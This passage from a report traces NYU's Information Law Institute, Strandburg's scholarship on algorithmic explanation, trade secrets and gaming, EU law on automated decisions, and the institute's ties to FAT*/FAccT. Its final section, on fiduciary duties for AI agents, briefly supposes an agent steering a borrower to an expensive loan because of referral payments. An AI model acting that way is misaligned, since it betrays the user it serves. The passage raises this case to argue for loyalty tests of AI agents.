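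The disclosures Strandburg proposes are much better at exposing carelessness or a badly chosen goal than a mistake that nobody thought to look for. She concedes that people anticipate such problems better when they can read the rule, and she leaves it to the agenda setters to decide whether an inscrutable tool is worth the risk. An agency could also build a readable model for comparison, as the hospital researchers did, though her framework does not require one.

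A readable model helps only if someone recognises the error. Selbst and Barocas imagine that the pneumonia model had relied on a diagnosis of skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor would find that strange but would have no obvious way to tell whether the model was wrong.

### Trade secrets

Vendors can claim that their software is a trade secret and so block even the explanations that Strandburg considers feasible. The November 2018 conference, which she organised with Dreyfuss and Powles, dealt with these claims. According to NYU Law, it aimed to bring experts on innovation and intellectual property into a debate that had been dominated by fairness, privacy and transparency. Participants discussed whether developers need secrecy as an incentive to build the tools, and how secrecy affects competition and the correction of errors. The case studies ranged from hiring and consumer credit to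 forensic evidence. Strandburg spoke with Eli Siems in the session on competition, and Selbst joined the closing discussion of solutions.

Jason Schultz, an NYU law professor, described a lawsuit that the union for Houston's public school teachers brought over software that evaluated their performance, according to NYU Law's *Trio of conferences explores the impact of Big Data and artificial intelligence*. The software company, SAS, refused to hand over its code. The judge did not force it to, but accepted the union's argument that the secrecy violated the teachers' right to due process, and the case settled soon afterwards. Schultz thought other plaintiffs could use the same strategy. It would not help most borrowers, however, because the constitutional right to due process protects people against the government, not against private banks.

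### When disclosure lets people game the system

Decision-makers also defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a system they understood. Kroll and colleagues accept this argument for tax audits and airport security, which is one reason they want proofs that work without disclosure. Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky discuss gaming at length in *The Algorithm Game* (2018), where they thank both Cofone and Strandburg. They define gaming as changing behaviour to affect an algorithm's estimate without changing the characteristic it is meant to measure. Zarsky, who had defended credit scoring against Pasquale in 2013, had argued earlier that if the US tax authority revealed whom it audits, everyone else would cheat more.

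Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that claims that people will game disclosed algorithms are often overblown. They consider a hypothetical tool for parole decisions that relies on proxies, or imperfect substitutes, at three points. The data stand in for facts about the prisoner, those facts are used to estimate her likelihood of rearrest, and rearrest stands in for violent crime. Officials can safely disclose that the tool predicts rearrest, because the prisoner has no influence over that choice. She can rarely falsify the data, which mostly come from records kept by others. The main thing she can change is therefore her own behaviour.

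Disclosure does harm only if several conditions hold together. The proxy must be loose enough for someone to improve it without deserving a better decision. Changing it must be possible, and worth doing to get the better decision. The person must also know roughly how the algorithm combines its inputs, since with a complex model she may have to change many things at once. A short applicant for a job stacking shelves cannot make herself taller, but if she learns that the employer counts height, she can argue that shorter workers are better at the lower shelves. A drug smuggler could stop buying last-minute plane tickets with cash, but might lose a useful way of avoiding attention.

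The paper also defends some people who do fool the algorithm. If a tool predicts rearrest for any offence, a prisoner who would never be violent might lie about a drug addiction and so correct the tool's mistake. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a prisoner who would be violent can tell the same lie and the tool can't distinguish between them.

Cofone and Strandburg recommend partial disclosure where full disclosure would be risky. A lender could name the features it uses but not their weights, or say only where its training data came from. They also point out that decision-makers may exaggerate this risk to hide bias or poor work. A software company that selects applicants by their magazine subscriptions has a good reason to keep that criterion secret, because anyone can subscribe. It could switch to grades in software engineering, which are harder to fake and probably a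 better guide to skill. NYU Law quotes Strandburg calling this a "third alternative", in which the decision-maker builds a less gameable algorithm and discloses it.

Their case against blanket secrecy is strong because it shows that anyone who objects to disclosure should have to say which fact people would exploit, and how. Their claim that gaming is possible in only a narrow range of situations is less secure, because it rests on reasoning and examples rather than measurements of how often people game real systems. Much of that claim also depends on models being too complicated for applicants to game, which may make them too complicated for applicants to challenge.

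### What EU law now requires

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the explanation of automated decisions and on trade secrets in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to information about the logic of such decisions. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarises the ruling as requiring an explanation of the procedure and principles, not disclosure of the algorithm. A company that claims a trade secret must submit it to a court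 or supervisory authority for assessment, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to make decisions about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which made it less certain when people could rely on Article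 86.

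## How the conferences connect to FAT* and FAccT

On 23 and 24 February 2018, ten months after the institute's conference on explanation, researchers met at NYU School of Law for the first FAT* (fairness, accountability and transparency) conference, now called ACM FAccT. The asterisk is a wildcard, added because the organisers wanted a wider range than earlier workshops had covered. Strandburg sat on the first programme committee with many people who had spoken at the institute's events, but the organisers did not mention the institute when they described the conference's origins.

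### The first FAT* conference

The organisers expected more than 450 people, according to a press release on ACM FAccT's website. They held the event in cooperation with the law school's Technology Law and Policy Clinic. Tickets cost $40, and ACM FAccT opened a waiting list once the conference was full. Solon Barocas, the general chair, taught at Cornell, which hosted the registration page.

Unlike the institute's conferences, FAT* published papers. Researchers submitted them for peer review, and 17 appear in PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). The programme committee gave two awards. One went to Menon and Williamson for a mathematical study of how much accuracy a model loses when it must be fair. The other went to Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues for a study of a model for screening calls to a child maltreatment hotline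 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

Chouldechova had spoken at the institute in 2017. So had Krishna Gummadi, Anupam Datta and Andrew Selbst, who each co-wrote one of the other papers. Selbst's paper, on the right to explanation, was the closest to the subject of the 2017 conference. He wrote it with Julia Powles, who helped Strandburg organise the conference on trade secrets later that year.

Sebastian Benthall, then a research scientist at NYU, thought the conference was a success but criticised its politics. In *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, Benthall (2018) objected that well-intentioned people were looking for technical remedies for social and economic problems. He noted that few papers directly criticised the large technology companies and many dealt with software used by local governments.

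His best example was a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial facial analysis software was less accurate for women and for darker-skinned people, and least accurate for darker-skinned women. In response, some of the companies made their software more accurate. Some of the audience saw this as a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate better surveillance technology. The disagreement points to a limit of algorithm audits, which can show that a system fails some people more than others but not whether anyone should use it.

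Benthall also wrote that many of the committee chairs were law professors, which seems to be an exaggeration. ACM FAccT lists 20 chairs, most from computing and only a few, such as Ryan Calo and Jason Schultz, from law. The organisers divided the papers into six tracks, and only one covered law, along with policy and social science.

### Committee members from the institute's programmes

The overlap with the institute is still large. The table compares the names on the FAT* list with those on the 2013, 2015 and 2017 programmes, including moderators. The count was made for this report.

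| Role at FAT* 2018 | People | On the 2015 or 2017 programme | On the 2013 programme only |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chair | 1 | Solon Barocas | |
| Programme committee chairs | 2 | | |
| Local chairs | 2 | Amanda Levendowski | |
| Track chairs | 15 | danah boyd, Alexandra Chouldechova, Anupam Datta, Christian Sandvig | Karrie Karahalios |
| Programme committee | 46 | Solon Barocas, Nicholas Diakopoulos, James Grimmelmann, Krishna Gummadi, Karen Levy, Zachary Lipton, David Robinson, Andrea Roth, Andrew Selbst, Katherine Strandburg, Sandra Wachter | Tal Zarsky |

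Barocas appears twice. Counting him once, 18 of the 65 people on the list had taken part in at least one of the three conferences.

This overlap doesn't show that the institute influenced FAT*. The field was small, and organisers tend to invite the same well-known researchers. A fairer test would compare the FAT* list with the programmes of similar conferences at other universities, since an overlap of a quarter might be ordinary. The influence could also have run the other way. By April 2017, computer scientists had been holding workshops on fairness for more than two years, and the institute may have found some of its technical speakers there.

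The conference schedule is slightly better evidence. FAT* had four tutorials meant to translate between fields. In one, a lawyer, a statistician and an entrepreneur explained pre-trial detention to computer scientists, and in another the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained 21 definitions of fairness to social scientists. ACM FAccT lists Robinson, Selbst, Levy and Seda Gürses as the chairs of these sessions, and all four had been on the institute's programmes in 2015 or 2017. None of the chairs of the other seven sessions had. Four sessions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the organisers drew on this group most for work between disciplines, which had been the purpose of the institute's conferences.

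### FAT/ML and its founders

The FAT* organisers wrote in their press release that the conference built on the success of FAT/ML, a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. They also credited workshops on recommender systems, natural language processing and data transparency.

FAT/ML first met in Montreal on 12 December 2014, as part of NIPS, a large machine learning conference. NIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* lists two organisers, Moritz Hardt and Barocas. An attendee's report, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), thanks both men for bringing people from law, computer science and policy together. Its author had started working on these questions in 2011, knowing of nobody else interested in them.

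Both founders attended the institute's 2013 conference. Barocas helped to organise it, and Hardt spoke on the panel that Strandburg moderated. In the programme, which Barocas helped to draw up, Hardt's panel came just before lunch and Barocas moderated the one just after lunch. Barocas and Hardt very probably met that day, if they didn't already know each other.

It is less clear whether they planned anything. Hardt's blog post about the conference, *Occupy algorithms*, mentions neither Barocas nor a workshop. He wrote that people were starting to mistrust what algorithms do for society, that some of this suspicion was justified, and that computer scientists might be wise to counteract the trend, starting by responding to the social problems. He saw this as a lot of what the conference had been about. Sixteen months later he was running a workshop on those problems. The conference may well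 have encouraged him, but he could have reached the same point through his own research.

A second possible connection is through the White House. In describing their workshop, Hardt and Barocas cited a review of big data that President Obama had ordered at the start of 2014, which warned of harms beyond the loss of privacy. During the review, the institute, the White House science office and Data & Society co-hosted a meeting on the social and ethical side of big data, according to Data & Society's *The Social, Cultural & Ethical Dimensions of "Big Data"* (2014). It was one of three such meetings, so the institute probably contributed only modestly to the review.

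The two explanations therefore overlap. FAT/ML was the direct predecessor of FAT*, and Barocas, one of FAT/ML's two founders, had helped to run the institute's first conference on algorithms. He is the clearest link between the institute's conferences and FAT*, and he might have brought many of the same people to FAT* even if the institute had held no more conferences after 2013.

### Pasquale's post and the AI Now symposium

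One participant, Frank Pasquale, did trace the discussion back to NYU before FAT* existed. In February 2016 he published a post on the legal blog Balkinization, *The Emerging Law of Algorithms, Robots, and Predictive Analytics*, about three conferences due that spring. They covered human rights and predictive analytics, robotics law, and algorithmic accountability in the professions, and he was helping to organise the last of these at Yale. Pasquale (2016) hoped they would continue "the dialogue started at NYU in 2013 about 'accountable algorithms'".

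Pasquale had given the main paper on one of the 2013 panels, so he was hardly neutral. Accountability was also only one of that conference's themes, and he may have been reading a later interest back into it. But he wrote two years before the first FAT* conference, so its success could not have influenced his memory. His remark is good evidence that legal scholars who worked on the subject saw 2013 as a beginning, but it is weak evidence of what computer scientists thought.

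The Information Law Institute's part in AI Now is much easier to establish. On 7 July 2016, the institute and the White House held a symposium, AI Now, on the social and economic effects artificial intelligence might have within ten years. The institute lists the symposium among its events. According to the AI Now Institute, 100 experts attended a closed workshop during the day and a free public session in the evening. They discussed inequality, labour, health care and ethics.

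According to NYU School of Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium on implications* (2016), the co-chairs were Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google. Crawford had spoken at the 2013 conference and moderated a panel in 2015, and Microsoft's *Recap* (2016) also lists her as a senior research fellow at the Information Law Institute. Whittaker later told a US House of Representatives committee that she and Crawford had founded the NYU-based AI Now in 2016, and described it as the first university research institute devoted to the social implications of AI.

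AI Now names the Information Law Institute as a partner in its first symposium, but the FAT* organisers did not name the institute. There is therefore stronger evidence that the institute helped to start AI Now than that it helped to start FAT*.

### FAccT in 2026

FAT* joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT, right after the 2020 conference. People from the institute's programmes stayed involved at first. ACM FAccT's *ACM FAT\* 2019 Committees* lists boyd as a general chair, Chouldechova as a programme chair and Deven Desai, who had spoken on regulation in 2017, as a local chair. In 2020 the organisers added sessions for critique and debate between disciplines, which Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, described as a new attempt to open up discussion. *Four Years of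 FAccT* (2022), a study of the conference's first years, called it the central venue for scholars in the area.

The 2026 conference took place in Montreal from 25 to 28 June, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026*. The programme chairs received 985 papers, a record and about a fifth more than the year before, and accepted 325. They published the figures in ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026), with the main subject that authors had chosen for each accepted paper:

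| Main subject | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 |
| Power and practice | 40 |
| System development and deployment | 32 |
| Law and policy | 30 |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 |

Law and policy therefore accounted for about 9 per cent of the papers. This probably understates how much the papers discussed law, because a paper on testing hiring software could discuss discrimination law at length and still count as evaluation. The programme also had a keynote panel on Canadian AI policy. Still, law is only one of six subjects at FAccT, whereas the institute organised its conferences around legal questions.

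The organisers also required authors to disclose any use of generative AI, and the ACM's rules barred them from using language models to write their text. Some reviewers suspected undisclosed use and spent time enforcing the policy instead of assessing the research. The chairs recommended that their successors keep the disclosure requirement and work out a systematic way to handle suspected violations.

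### The institute and Strandburg since 2023

The institute held a roundtable on large language models in July 2023, and part of its research has since moved from software that makes decisions about people to software that acts for them. For example, a bank does not usually owe the loan applicant loyalty, but if she told an AI agent to find her the best loan, she would expect it to act in her interest, even if a lender had paid the agent's developer for referrals.

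The law already has rules for human agents in this position. Lawyers and many financial advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties of loyalty and care. In NYU School of Law's *AI and Agency Law*, the institute asks how AI systems could comply with such duties and who should enforce them. One of its projects starts from the idea that people cannot meaningfully consent to a contract with an AI whose work they cannot understand. The institute also presents this research as a way to manage AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and so prevent catastrophic risks.

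On 4 and 5 June 2026 it hosted a workshop on the subject in Vanderbilt Hall, where FAT* had first met. The programme, NYU School of Law's *Fiduciary Duties and AI*, lists the GliaNet Alliance as co-organiser and the Future of Life Foundation as sponsor. Benthall, who had criticised FAT* for its faith in technical remedies, opened the workshop and led several sessions, but Strandburg is not in the programme.

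The speakers included lawyers, computer scientists and people from companies already using AI. Kate Ring of the investment company Stash spoke about giving clients investment advice through AI. Two speakers from Consumer Reports discussed how to turn principles of agency law into tests of an agent's behaviour, and Dazza Greenwood presented tests for loyalty. Other sessions covered when a human fiduciary may hand a decision to an AI and who should be liable when several companies have contributed to one system.

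Tests of this kind are needed because an agent would still be hard to check on even if it had a duty of loyalty. For example, an applicant whose AI agent recommends an expensive loan would not see the cheaper offers it had passed over. Strandburg had raised the same difficulty about automated decisions.

Strandburg's own recent work includes an article on synthetic data, which is data that a program generates to resemble records from the real world. She wrote it with Ignacio Cofone, her co-author on gaming, and Nicholas Tilmes. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, argue that regulators should worry less about whether data is "real" and more about the assumptions behind it. They distinguish three types:

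- **Transformed data** starts from collected records and alters them, usually to protect privacy. A hospital might shift patients' ages slightly while keeping the overall distribution. The result is normally less faithful to the world than the original records.
- **Augmented data** adds artificial records to collected ones in order to correct their gaps, using assumptions about what is missing.
- **Simulated data** comes almost entirely from background knowledge. It can be very reliable when the rules are known, as they are for a board game or for gravity.

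Their main example is a hiring tool that Amazon tried to build. The company trained it on past résumés, most of them from men, and the tool learned to mark down résumés that showed the applicant was a woman. Amazon could in principle have added artificial résumés from successful women, but it would have had to assume what such résumés look like, and its own records held too few examples to check the assumption.

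If the training data was augmented or simulated, the record of it that Strandburg had wanted agencies to keep would also need to state what the developers had assumed about the people missing from the data.
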